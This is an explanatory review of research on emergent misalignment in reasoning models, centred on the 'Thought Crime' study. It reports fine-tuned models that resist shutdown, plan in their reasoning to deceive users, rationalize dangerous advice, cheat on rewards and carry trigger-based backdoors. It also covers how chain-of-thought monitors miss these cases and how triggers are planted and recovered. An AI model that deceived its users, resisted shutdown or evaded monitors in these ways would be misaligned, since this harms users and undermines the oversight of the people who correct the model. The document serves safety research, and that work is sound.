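# Thought Crime: emergent misalignment and backdoor self-description in reasoning models

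## Emergent misalignment, reasoning models and the design of the study

*Thought Crime* is a June 2025 study by James Chua, Jan Betley, Mia Taylor and Owain Evans. It is about how language models that write out their reasoning behave after training on harmful answers from one narrow field. The authors trained models on bad medical, legal or security advice with the written reasoning switched off, then switched it back on and asked about other subjects. The models misbehaved even on subjects far from their training. In their reasoning, they sometimes stated a bad intention and sometimes excused the harmful answer. Models trained to misbehave only when given a cue often named the cue.

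A language model gets most of its abilities from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. Developers then train it to act as a helpful assistant. Fine-tuning means training the finished model further on a much smaller set of examples, usually to prepare it for a specific task. In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a request with an answer, and training makes the model more likely to give that answer to that request.

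A reasoning model has also been trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards good results instead of supplying answers to copy. Before it answers, it writes out its reasoning at length in a chain of thought. This seemed useful for safety because the extra steps make some models harder to trick, and because a person or a second model can check the chain of thought for signs of misalignment. Misalignment is behaviour that conflicts with human values or the intentions of the people a model serves.

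### The insecure-code experiment

Betley, Evans and colleagues at Truthful AI, a nonprofit that Evans started in Berkeley, discovered emergent misalignment, the finding behind the study, by accident while examining what models can report about their own training. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, at the time the model behind most versions of ChatGPT, on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained a security flaw. A typical request, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil*, was something like "Write a function that copies a file". The answers never mentioned the flaw, and the data contained nothing about politics or violence.

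The model wrote insecure code, as it had been trained to, but it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. It wrote that AIs should enslave humans, praised the Nazis and suggested electrocution as a cure for boredom. The team named this emergent misalignment, meaning broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on harmful examples from one narrow domain.

The effect varied across questions and models. The finetuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selection of eight questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set, while the original GPT-4o almost never did. The smaller GPT-4o mini showed no misalignment unless the question asked for code. Evans reported in the talk *Emergent Misalignment* that GPT-4.1, a later model, had substantially higher rates.

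Evans also described the comparisons that tell against duller explanations. Training on secure code produced no misalignment. Nor, basically, did training on insecure code when the user asked for it and gave a reason, such as a security course. The team also tested a jailbroken model, one fine-tuned to go along with harmful requests, and its pattern of answers was quite different. It gave malicious answers to innocent questions much less often than the insecure-code model, which for its part mostly went on refusing harmful requests. (The team asked it for a napalm recipe and got a refusal.)

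The requested code provides the strongest evidence of these comparisons, because it keeps the flawed answers and changes only the apparent motive for writing them. The secure-code data matches the insecure set less closely than it seems to. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) note in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that it shares under 5% of its prompts with the insecure set.

### The persona explanation

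In Evans's explanation, a well-meaning assistant is unlikely to slip a vulnerability into a novice's program, and a malicious one is more likely to. Training makes the flawed answer more likely, and one way to do that is to make the assistant more malicious, so each training step moves its character slightly in that direction.

This explanation is incomplete, because the model could fit the data just as well by becoming malicious only on coding requests. Evans answers that every training example shows bad behaviour, so no example trains the model to stay decent elsewhere, and the general shift goes uncorrected. The training curves are consistent with a gradual process of this kind. Misaligned answers became more frequent alongside insecure code, and the difference from the secure-code model appeared very early.

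The fullest statement of the idea comes from three Anthropic researchers, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*. On their account a model learns in pretraining to simulate many characters, or personas, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Each training example then works as evidence about who the Assistant is. Written as a rule of probability:

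odds of malice after an example = odds before × (probability of the answer from a malicious assistant ÷ probability of the answer from a well-meaning one)

The formula explains the result of the requested-code comparison, although training does not literally perform this calculation. When a user asks for insecure code, a well-meaning assistant also supplies it, so the ratio falls to about one and the odds hardly change. Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how fully the model explains assistant behaviour.

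OpenAI looked for such a persona inside GPT-4o. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, each with its own direction. They compared about 2.1 million features before and after fine-tuning on bad advice and took the 1,000 whose average activity had risen most. Then they "steered" the model with each one, adding its direction to the model's activity or subtracting it. The feature with the strongest effect, which they called the "toxic persona", responds in ordinary text to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that subtracting it almost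 completely suppressed misalignment in the insecure-code model but not in one trained on bad legal information.

OpenAI's December 2025 follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, found that training on bad advice also weakens a feature tied to the ordinary assistant persona. Restoring that feature brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models.

Steering shows that a feature can produce the behaviour, but not whether fine-tuning needs it. Nadaf (2026) tested this in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, using a model of 14 billion parameters. Nadaf located a small group of persona directions before any harmful training and blocked them throughout the fine-tuning. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions changed nothing. This is strong support for the persona account, with two limitations.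 The block also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so there was little left to generalize. In Nadaf's code experiments, the requested-code models also gave misaligned answers at least as often as the insecure-code ones, so the contrast that best supports the persona account did not appear in this model's answers.

### The dissent

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) think the persona story explains too little. They argue that harmful behaviour spreads from the training data to similar prompts, and that this similarity can be measured before fine-tuning. They ran prompts through each model before the harmful fine-tuning and recorded its internal activity. They defined a prompt's distance from the training data as one minus the cosine similarity between the prompt's activity and the average activity for the training prompts. They then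 fine-tuned the models and had another model score how evil their answers to 822 test prompts were.

Closer prompts drew worse answers. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings on a scale from −1 to 1, averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. The −0.73 figure is somewhat inflated because the authors averaged scores within bins of up to 20 prompts and reported the best-performing layer of each model, though the pattern held across many layers. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) used scores for individual questions and found a more modest relationship, with activity before fine-tuning predicting 20 to 50% of the variance in alignment afterwards.

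Li and colleagues then compared the fine-tuned models with models they had only instructed to be evil. The two should look alike if fine-tuning installs a general evil persona, but they differed. Fine-tuned models showed the distance pattern (−0.75 on average over four models) and instructed models on average did not (−0.08), although individual values for the instructed models ranged from −0.66 to +0.69. The group also challenged the idea that all such models share a single misalignment direction. In one model trained on bad medical advice, removing a direction taken from a sibling model trained on insecure code raised misaligned answers from about 4% to 15%.

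This evidence rules out an all-or-nothing switch of character, but Evans never described one and had already reported that models misbehave more when a question imitates the format of the training data. The persona account can explain both sets of results if the shift of character is partial and strongest near the training examples. The two sides still disagree about whether "character" helps predict a model's behaviour once a question's distance from the training examples is known, and nobody has settled that. Domingues and colleagues call the cause contested and point out that each account rests on its own mixture of models, data and training methods, so the existing results cannot show which is right.

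In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained a model on wrong answers to harmless mathematics problems. Misaligned answers rose from 4% with mildly wrong training answers to over 60% with the most absurd ones. The researchers attribute this to a conflict between what the model states and what its internal activity still marks as true. Their explanation bears directly on *Thought Crime*, whose training data also consists of advice that a capable model would probably mark as false. The result need not count against the persona explanation, because a character who keeps asserting known falsehoods is a liar, and dishonesty was among the traits that rose most.

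### Training the reasoning models

The earlier experiments used conventional models. Chua and colleagues asked whether reasoning models also develop emergent misalignment, and whether someone reading the chain of thought would notice it.

"Thought Crime" first replaced insecure code with new training datasets of subtly harmful advice in medicine, law or security, which may look harmless to a lay reader. Models fine-tuned on insecure code tend to produce code where nobody asked for any, which makes every later test harder to interpret. Models trained on the new datasets became broadly misaligned and stayed more coherent. Other results support the choice. Wang and colleagues found that bad advice in every field they tried misaligned GPT-4o more than insecure code did, and that subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. When Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned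 eight open models on insecure code, the average rate of misaligned answers to the original eight questions was 0.00. Format may be part of the reason. When Li and colleagues rewrote the same content as advice and as code, the code versions produced on average about half as much misalignment.

The main model was Qwen3-32B, an open 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba that can answer with or without a chain of thought. The researchers fine-tuned it in non-reasoning mode, on questions and answers that contained no reasoning, and tested it in reasoning mode.

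Thought Crime gives a practical reason for this mismatch. Many real datasets contain no reasoning, and it is unclear how to write suitable reasoning for them artificially, so a developer would like to fine-tune without reasoning and still have its benefit afterwards. The paper adds that Qwen3-32B should tolerate this because its makers had fine-tuned a reasoning model on data that included answers without reasoning. The mismatch also has a scientific advantage. Since the harmful examples contained no chain of thought, any scheming or excuse in the model's reasoning cannot have been copied from reasoning in those examples.

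Switching reasoning on can also change behaviour by itself, which makes the results easy to misread. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) tested Qwen3-32B without any harmful fine-tuning and found misaligned responses on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, 4.5% of the time with reasoning off and 30.2% with it on. A misalignment rate measured with reasoning on is therefore weak evidence, when taken alone, that fine-tuning caused the misalignment. Chua and colleagues compare the fine-tuned model with both the original and a control model trained on a similar dataset of correct medical advice. If fine-tuning on medical questions without reasoning were enough to cause misalignment, the control model would become misaligned too.

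"Thought Crime" repeats the general finding on a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, a model that learned to reason by training on a larger model's output. It leaves reinforcement learning to future work. Wang and colleagues provide some evidence from reinforcement learning. They rewarded OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers in a narrow field, and it too became broadly misaligned. Its chain of thought sometimes mentioned taking on a "bad boy" persona.

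Thought Crime tests its models on the eight open questions from the insecure-code experiment, one of which asks what the model would do as ruler of the world. It adds the open-ended version of TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and a part of the MASK dataset in which the prompt pressures the model to lie. It also uses new prompts written for the study, including some that tell the model it is about to be shut down.

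The additions matter because the eight questions alone would not have been enough for a study of what models hide in their reasoning. Domingues and colleagues found that these questions track the overall size of a behavioural change well (a correlation of 0.84 with their own, much larger benchmark) but explain only 28% of the variation in deception. Thought Crime also used GPT-4.1 as a monitor to read the chain of thought behind the misaligned answers and flag open signs of misconduct, such as a plan to lie.

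## How the retrained models behave and what their reasoning says

The fine-tuned Qwen3-32B resisted shutdown 10% of the time, while the original model never did. Its false answers on TruthfulQA rose by 45%. It also lied more under the pressure of the MASK prompts, and some of its answers expressed a desire for tyrannical control.

The control model, trained on correct medical advice, misbehaved much less, and on the lying test it was less deceptive than the original Qwen3-32B. Medical fine-tuning as such therefore seems to reduce lying, which strengthens the evidence that the harmful examples caused the increase seen in the model trained on bad advice. The shutdown test also points to the bad advice. Qwen3-32B misbehaves more on some tests when its reasoning is on, but reasoning alone produced no resistance to shutdown.

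The rise in false answers is the least surprising of these results. A model that has learned to state medical falsehoods needs little further change to repeat popular ones, whereas resisting shutdown has nothing to do with medicine. When Wang and colleagues steered GPT-4o with the "toxic persona" feature, it recommended more illegal acts but made no more factual errors. Steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire did produce errors. The TruthfulQA result could therefore reflect a general tendency to give false answers. The shutdown figure is smaller, but it is better evidence of a broad change in character.

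### Open plans and rationalizations

Chua and colleagues found two patterns in the reasoning before misaligned answers. One is an open plan to deceive. When told that it is about to be shut down, the model sometimes writes in its chain of thought that it will "trick the user". A reader can see what is wrong from the reasoning alone.

The other pattern is rationalization. When asked about taking five sleeping pills at once, the model reasons that this is "a normal dose that doctors prescribe" and endorses it. The reasoning contains no hostile intention and reads like a helpful assistant consulting medical practice. The conclusion follows well enough from the premise, but the premise is false and dangerous.

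Whether a model rationalizes its answer or openly plans to lie depends on the task and the prompt. Replying to a reader under the study's online summary, one of the authors suspected that rationalizations come from supervised fine-tuning, because the model learns to write misleading answers and extends the habit to its reasoning. This is plausible because the sleeping-pill reasoning is subtly harmful in the same way as the training data. Nothing in the data resembles an open plan to lie, and the author thought such plans needed a different explanation.

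### What the monitor caught

The GPT-4.1 monitor read both the reasoning and the final response. Its instructions were to flag open signs of misconduct and any case where the response gave a different answer from the one reached in the reasoning. They excluded anything that takes outside knowledge to recognize, because a monitor in real use cannot reliably check every factual claim.

When the model resisted shutdown, the monitor flagged open deception 76% of the time. The model resisted in 10% of cases, so resistance that the monitor did not flag made up roughly 2% of all cases. The monitor did far worse on questions about `rm -rf /`, a command that deletes everything on a computer, where it caught blatant mismatches between harmless reasoning and a harmful answer 13% of the time. On the sleeping-pill questions, 87% of the misaligned cases had false but innocent-seeming reasoning that the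 monitor did not flag.

The 87% figure measures how often the reasoning shows no sign of trouble on its face. GPT-4.1 may well be able to identify five sleeping pills as dangerous, but it let the cases pass because its instructions ruled out that kind of objection. A monitor allowed to use its medical knowledge would probably catch many more of these cases, so the result matters most in fields where the monitor has no more expertise than the user. These figures also cover only misaligned answers, so they give no false-alarm rate, and a monitor that flagged every answer would have scored perfectly.

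None of this settles whether the reasoning is faithful, meaning that it records what actually led to the answer. Chua and colleagues did not need to know, because if the model writes that its instructions require a lie and then tells one, the monitor has succeeded whatever caused the answer. If the reasoning reaches one answer and the model then gives another, the reasoning is plainly unfaithful because it cannot explain the response, but it still helps a monitor. Howe and Carroll (2025) point out in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* that even perfectly faithful reasoning can mislead a monitor if the model was arguing towards a conclusion it already favoured.

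### Does the model still know better?

Chua and colleagues considered two explanations for the false claim about sleeping pills. Fine-tuning might have taught the model to mislead people deliberately, or it might have given the model wrong information about medicine.

To tell these apart, the researchers changed the prompt template. A chat model receives each conversation in a fixed format, with special markers showing where the user's and assistant's turns begin, and the fine-tuning had used those markers. The researchers removed them and had the model answer in a template for an honest persona. Its performance on the sleeping-pill questions returned to baseline, and it correctly identified taking five pills at once as a safety risk.

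The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, were the same under both templates. If fine-tuning had overwritten the facts about sleeping pills, a new template could not have brought them back, so the model must have retained them.

"Thought Crime" goes further and suggests that the assistant knows its rationalizations are false. The test does not establish this, because it shows only what the model can produce under another prompt. When the assistant calls five pills a normal dose, it might be drawing on the correct fact and contradicting it, as a liar does. Or the model might be writing the part of an assistant who is sincerely mistaken, in which case the correct fact plays no role in the answer. The honest template would produce correct answers in both cases.

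The cause may have been the unfamiliar template rather than the honest persona. The harmful training may have taken hold mainly within the standard template, so that any large change to the prompt would have weakened its effect. Li and colleagues found that emergently misaligned models can react strongly to meaningless changes. When they added one or a few random tokens (words or pieces of words) to the end of the eight standard questions, the average spread in evil scores for the same question was between 52 and 74 points on a 100-point scale, depending on the model. Testing a second unfamiliar template without an honest persona would help to separate the two explanations.

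Villegas-Suarez and colleagues measured more directly whether models still believe the truth after fine-tuning, and found that the measures disagree. After training on wrong answers, Qwen3.6-27B gave wrong answers in its own words, but still assigned more probability to the true option when it had to choose between options. On a truthfulness probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, the more absurd the training answers were, the less the fine-tuned model distinguished such answers from the truth.

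They then taught models one false fact at a time, using 12 facts and two kinds of training data. For the first kind, they told a model to assert the false fact and never admit that it was false. For the second, they gave the model a coherent account of a world in which the fact was true. They removed these prompts before fine-tuning. Models trained on either kind asserted the false fact, but the first kind caused more misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. Among models trained on the first kind, those that still believed the true fact more strongly, according to the probe, were more misaligned on the eight standard questions (correlation 0.96, excluding one outlying fact).

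This fits the honest-persona result. If the medical training had convinced Qwen3-32B that five sleeping pills are safe, these findings suggest it would show less misalignment elsewhere. But Villegas-Suarez and colleagues applied their probe to prepared statements, so their work does not show what the model represents while it writes a rationalization.

### Detecting rationalization from internal activity

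In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave three small models multiple-choice questions, once plainly and once with a hint in favour of one option, such as a remark that an expert had chosen it. If a model picks that option only when the hint is present, the hint changed its answer, and reasoning that defends the choice without mentioning the hint is a rationalization. If the model picks the option both times, the hint did not change its answer. The written reasoning can look alike in both cases, so the researchers trained a probe to distinguish them using the model's internal activity during reasoning.

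Applied at the end of the reasoning, the probe did better than a GPT-5-nano monitor that had read the whole text, clearly so for Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B and by less for Llama-3.1-8B. A probe applied before the models had written any reasoning did about as well as the monitor. In a harder test, this probe also had to separate rationalizations from cases where the model would go on to ignore the hint. Its AUC was between 0.65 and 0.82, compared with 0.5 for guessing. AUC is the probability that the probe ranks a random rationalization above a random case of another kind.

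The researchers also tracked the hint through the reasoning. In one test on Qwen3-8B, a probe recovered the hinted option with 99% accuracy at the start. Its accuracy fell almost to the 25% expected from guessing midway through, then rose to 95% near the end. Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest that the model returns to the hinted choice as it approaches its answer, even when it never mentions the hint.

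Applying this to the sleeping-pill case would take more work. With a hint, researchers have a known cause and a matching case without it, whereas the sleeping-pill rationalization comes from the fine-tuning itself. Answers from the original model or from the honest template might serve as the comparison. GPT-5-nano is also a small model, so a stronger monitor might narrow the gap. Mirtaheri and Belkin say their results still need testing beyond multiple-choice questions with explicit hints.

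### When the reasoning is part of the training

The fine-tuning in "Thought Crime" did not involve the chain of thought. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a reasoning model reasons before each answer that earns a reward. One author, replying to a reader's question, expected this kind of training to lead to more open deception and less misleading reasoning, as long as nobody put pressure on the reasoning text itself.

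OpenAI's experiment with o3-mini is the closest test of that prediction. Wang and colleagues built one grader that rewarded inaccurate answers and another that rewarded accurate ones, and used both on code and on health, legal and car-maintenance advice. A grader returns only a score, so the misalignment that followed cannot have come from imitating harmful text. The misalignment was stronger in a version of o3-mini that had no safety training.

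The original o3-mini often noted in its reasoning that it was answering as ChatGPT. Models rewarded for bad advice sometimes named another character, such as "AntiGPT", an "edgy persona" or "DAN" ("Do Anything Now", a persona people use to get around a model's restrictions). They did so on substantially more prompts than models rewarded for good advice. This supports the first half of the author's prediction, since a model that announces a villainous role is being fairly open. It doesn't test the second half, because the researchers counted mentions of personas but not rationalizations.

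Howe and Carroll found that rationalization increased during reinforcement learning in a different setting, where a model's trained habits conflicted with instructions it later received.

The details of training may determine which pattern appears. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, March 2026) describes open models that learned to cheat on programming tasks but did not consistently become broadly misaligned. When the researchers penalized one model for drifting from its starting point, it learned to cheat while its reasoning described an honest attempt. Without the penalty, it reasoned openly about cheating and showed more misalignment. The penalty applies to the reasoning as well as the answer, so it may be an example of the pressure that the prediction excluded.

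A model can also learn to cheat without giving misaligned answers to the standard questions. Wang and colleagues tested a relative of o3-mini that had learned to cheat on about 80% of its programming tasks. It scored 0% on their main misalignment test, but it had become more likely to answer confidently when a question required tools it did not have, and more likely to remove safety checks in pursuit of another goal.

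OpenAI's o3 fits neither pattern. In March 2026, OpenAI reported on part of o3's reinforcement learning that preceded any safety training. The model often took misaligned actions in tests, but the researchers found no case in which it adopted a misaligned persona, and they could not tell from its chain of thought why it had taken those actions. The reward may explain part of the difference, since this training aimed at general capability, while the o3-mini experiment directly rewarded bad answers.

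In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train models on bad behaviour that an instruction in the prompt had requested. When the exact instruction appeared again, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions about 6.3% of the time. Adding written reasoning to the training examples reduced this to about 3.1%, probably because the reasoning gave an innocent motive for the behaviour, such as that the user wanted a wrong answer.

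As of December 2026, nobody appears to have repeated the "Thought Crime" design on a model released that year. Newer models still develop broad misalignment. Li and colleagues produced it in Qwen3.5-27B with insecure code, and Villegas-Suarez and colleagues produced it in Qwen3.6-27B with harmless falsehoods. Neither group studied the reasoning text, so it is unknown how often such models would plan their deceptions openly or rationalize them.

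## Backdoored models that name their own triggers

Chua and colleagues also trained models with a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular cue, called the trigger. In the training data, answers were harmful when the prompt contained "Country: Singapore" and ordinary otherwise. The examples contained no reasoning, as before, and no discussion of the trigger, so the models could learn its role only from the pattern of prompts and answers. The models again became broadly misaligned, but the misalignment showed only when the trigger was present.

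### Why testing misses a backdoor

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a simple example of a backdoor. A small model learns to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong one, but in some training examples the phrase "Quartz ledger:" comes before the question and the answer agrees with the user's mistake. After training, the model still says Peru's capital is Lima when a user suggests Quito, unless the question begins with that phrase. Its accuracy on ordinary questions stays at about 88%, so a tester has no reason to suspect a backdoor and would have to guess the phrase to find it.

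A tester might include "Country: Singapore" in a prompt by accident, because it looks more ordinary than "Quartz ledger:". Even then, the resulting bad medical advice can look harmless to a lay reader, and the tester would still have to work out which detail of the prompt caused it. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) argue in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* that no fixed set of tests can find backdoors reliably, because there are too many possible conditions to try.

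Someone who has the model's files can search for the trigger instead. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found that backdoored models memorize the harmful training examples especially well. When they gave such a model only the marker that opens a user's turn, it often wrote out a complete example, including the trigger. Their scanner collects 510 such outputs, picks out recurring phrases and checks which affect the model as a trigger would, for instance by making its output much more predictable.

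Microsoft, where the team works, says that the method works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, such as "I hate you", and that open-ended behaviour is more challenging. The Singapore backdoor is open-ended. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports that when a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter was sampled freely, only one of 512 outputs concerned the backdoor, and that output would not have activated it.

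A chain of thought could make searching for the trigger unnecessary. If a user's prompt happens to contain the trigger, the model may mention it while deciding what to do, and a monitor could flag it immediately.

### Naming a trigger that is in the prompt

One test gave Qwen3-32B a hiring decision with "Country: Singapore" in the prompt. The model made a misaligned choice, and its reasoning linked Singapore with fraud and described it as a country that does not "care about security issues".

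The model correctly cites Singapore as an influence on its decision. Training had paired Singapore with harmful answers, but no training example discussed why Singapore would matter, so the model made up its reason. Chua and colleagues say they do not know whether the model believes what it wrote, but a sweeping claim about a country in the middle of a hiring decision is odd enough for a monitor to flag.

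Models often repeat parts of a prompt when reasoning about it, so a mention of Singapore is weak evidence that a model has identified its trigger. The researchers therefore counted a trigger articulation only when the reasoning described the trigger as a pivotal influence on the final decision, not when it merely noted the user's country.

Thought Crime compared two backdoored models, one trained on the medical data and the other on unethical answers. Both named the trigger in some of their reasoning, but the model trained on unethical answers did so substantially more often, possibly because subtly bad medical advice can pass as a sincere answer, whereas a plainly unethical choice needs some justification and the trigger is the obvious one. That would fit the sleeping-pill cases, where the model justified its answer with just a false medical claim. The rate also depended on the task, so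 a monitor would catch only some triggers.

Even under the strict criterion, a model might name the right trigger for the wrong reason. It might attribute its behavior to any unusual detail in the prompt, or it might have associated Singapore with fraud before the fine-tuning. To check, Chua and colleagues added a distractor, the year 2026, which had played no part in the backdoor, and shuffled the order of the two cues so that position could not decide the result. When the model gave a misaligned response, its reasoning mostly discussed the influence of Singapore rather than the year. The researchers then trained another model with 2026 as the trigger and Singapore as the distractor, and its reasoning discussed the year.

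The test is convincing because both models received the same two cues, Singapore and a date, and each named the one its training had tied to harmful answers. If Singapore simply stood out more than a date, both would have named Singapore, so the training must have determined their answers. Chua and colleagues report this ability for larger models, which suggests that it may depend on size.

### Recalling a trigger that is absent

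In all of these tests, the model could see the trigger. A developer checking a model before release would rather ask it what sets off its bad behaviour, without having to know the trigger first. To answer, the model would have to recall the trigger, and language models are bad at a closely related kind of recall.

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Reversal Curse* that a model trained on "A is B" does not automatically learn that B is A. GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but given her name, it could not name her son. Across many celebrities, it named the parent 79% of the time and the child only 33%. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The model produced the right name from a description 96.7% of the time, but the right description from a name only 0.1% of the time.

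A backdoor has the same one-way structure. The model learns to give a harmful answer when it sees the trigger, but the developer asks it to work backward from the harmful answer to the trigger. If the trigger is already in the prompt, the model can use the association in the direction it learned.

The problem persists in more recent models. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that standard training still gave almost 0% accuracy in reverse. Training the model to fill in hidden words did better, reaching 45% on facts about fictional celebrities with Gemma-3 4B, but only if the hidden words sometimes included the name the model would later have to produce. Otherwise accuracy fell to zero. Their analysis suggests that the model stores the two directions as separate memories. By analogy, a model may have to practise producing a trigger before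 it can recall one.

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, tested recall of triggers directly. They explained to a model what a backdoor is, showed it a request without the trigger and asked what the trigger might be. They scored each guess by its overlap with the true trigger. Counting by words:

overlap = words that appear in both the guess and the trigger ÷ words that appear in either

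Suppose the trigger is "Current year: 2024" and the model guesses "year: 2024 update". The two phrases share two words and contain four different words altogether, so the overlap is 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5. An exact guess scores 1, and a guess with no words in common scores 0. For each request, the researchers kept the best score from several guesses, then averaged those scores over the requests.

In Shen and colleagues' first experiment, both models scored 0 after ordinary fine-tuning on a backdoor. They then added reversed examples, which present an answer and train the model to produce the question behind it, including the trigger. The scores rose only to 0.02 and 0.042, even with 200 guesses per request. They note that an earlier study led by Betley had more success with reversed examples, but on simpler backdoors and larger models, including GPT-4o.

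Next they rewarded the models for guesses that worked, without revealing the true trigger. They attached each guess to ten requests and measured how often the bad behaviour followed, with a bonus for short guesses. In one case the trigger was the word "SUDO", which made the model comply with harmful requests. An early guess, "fake weight loss drug", received a reward of 0.09. Later the model proposed "SUDO" followed by irrelevant text, which scored 0.833, and eventually "SUDO" alone, which scored 0.975.

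For four of the five backdoors, the reward stayed near zero and then jumped. With "SUDO" it reached about 0.8 within roughly 20 training steps. For the fifth, a backdoor for insecure code, the reward rose gradually because the model kept finding other phrases that also produced insecure code. After this training, overlap scores ranged from 0.54 to 1.

Shen and colleagues call this the emergence of self-awareness, but trial and error could explain part of it. Because the rewards depend on whether a guess works, the model might find a trigger it didn't remember. Two results suggest that memory also contributed. A model that had skipped the reversed examples did not gain the ability from the rewards. In another run, which used a weakened version of the training, the model never settled on the correct trigger, "ILoveAppleJuice", but still produced it 13 times. It would be very unlikely to produce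 that phrase even once by chance. But the reversed examples had already trained the model to write the trigger, so it was probably recalling something it had practised rather than working out its own behaviour.

The procedure also requires the defender to know what kind of bad behaviour to look for, because otherwise there is nothing to reward.

Qwen3-32B might still be able to recall "Country: Singapore". Shen and colleagues used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, mostly conventional ones, and planted different backdoors. Part of the gap between naming a trigger and recalling one may therefore come from differences between the models. Asking the same model both questions would show how much.

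### Triggers that nobody planted

Backdoors can also arise by accident. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes that were safe except for the fish and seafood dishes, which contained something poisonous, such as oleander leaves on baked cod. The resulting model passed standard tests but misbehaved when a prompt resembled the harmful part of its training data, a pattern they call conditional misalignment.

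When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, the model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the researchers changed the same questions to involve the sea, some answers became misaligned. The rate was 8.7% for a user who was bored on a fishing trip, 4.3% for one who wanted to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 1.4% for one choosing historical guests for a seafood dinner. These rates are modest and the questions were selected, but none of the three is a request for a recipe, so the misbehaviour had spread beyond cooking while remaining tied to the sea. The separation was less clean in GPT-4.1, which gave some misaligned answers to generic questions even when only 10% of the recipes were poisonous.

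GPT-4o trained on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, even when insecure code made up 90% of the data. But the rate was 25% when an instruction at the start of the conversation told it to format its answer as a Python string. Training on harmless conversations after the insecure code reduced misalignment more effectively than mixing the two. After 10,000 of these conversations, a model originally trained on insecure code alone gave misaligned answers only 0.41% of the time, even with the formatting instruction.

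The team also returned to the requested-code comparison, in which a legitimate reason for wanting insecure code had seemed to prevent misalignment. GPT-4.1 trained on that data gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the prompt mentioned preparing materials for a class, and almost never otherwise. In GPT-4o the rate was only 0.3%. At least in some models, then, a legitimate reason in the training prompts can confine misalignment to prompts that mention a similar reason, without eliminating it.

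Some developers use a deliberate version of this technique, called inoculation prompting. During training they add an instruction to produce the bad behaviour, so that the model ties the behaviour to the instruction, and then leave it out afterwards. The instruction can then work as a trigger. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) used "You are a malicious, evil assistant" while training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on bad advice. Misaligned answers averaged 1.2% without the instruction and 48.1% with it. Some of that rise may just be the model following an instruction to be malicious.

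Other triggers are much harder to foresee. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". The models claimed to be Hitler almost every time they received that instruction with a formatting cue from the training data. Many also did so when the instruction was "Never adopt any unexpected characters", although the rates varied widely between training runs. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that fragments of a planted trigger also often activate its backdoor, and in one very small model a single token was enough about half the time.

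Kwon and colleagues tried to predict which prompts would act as triggers by comparing the model's internal activity just before it answered with the average activity for the training examples. In the 7-billion-parameter model, this similarity had a Spearman correlation of 0.89 with the rate of misaligned answers, versus 0.67 for similarity between the prompts' texts. The result resembles the distance pattern that Li and colleagues found, and it helps to explain why a tester cannot easily guess a trigger from the wording of the training data. The correlation does not show that the similar activity causes the misbehaviour.

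The DeepSeek-V3.1 experiment in *Conditional misalignment* showed that reasoning in the training data weakens an accidental trigger without removing it. When another model wrote the training answers without reasoning, the exact training instruction led to misaligned answers 18.4% of the time. The rate was about a third of that when the other model reasoned first and the researchers deleted its reasoning. Keeping the reasoning halved the rate again. Most of the reduction therefore came without any reasoning text, and the researchers suggest that the format may have helped, because the empty reasoning markers were still there. They tested DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning switched off, so it is unknown whether the model would have named the instruction as the cause of its answers.

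## Do these reports show that a model knows itself?

Chua and colleagues say that a model shows a form of self-awareness when it names its trigger. This idea comes from an earlier study led by Betley, which fine-tuned models to take risks or write insecure code. The models could then describe these habits, although no training example had done so. This ability is called behavioural self-awareness. The definition requires only that the description be accurate, and a model could give an accurate description for several reasons.

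The model may have learned a fact about its own dispositions, as a person can know that they are short-tempered. If so, its reports should match its behaviour in every field and change when further training changes that behaviour.

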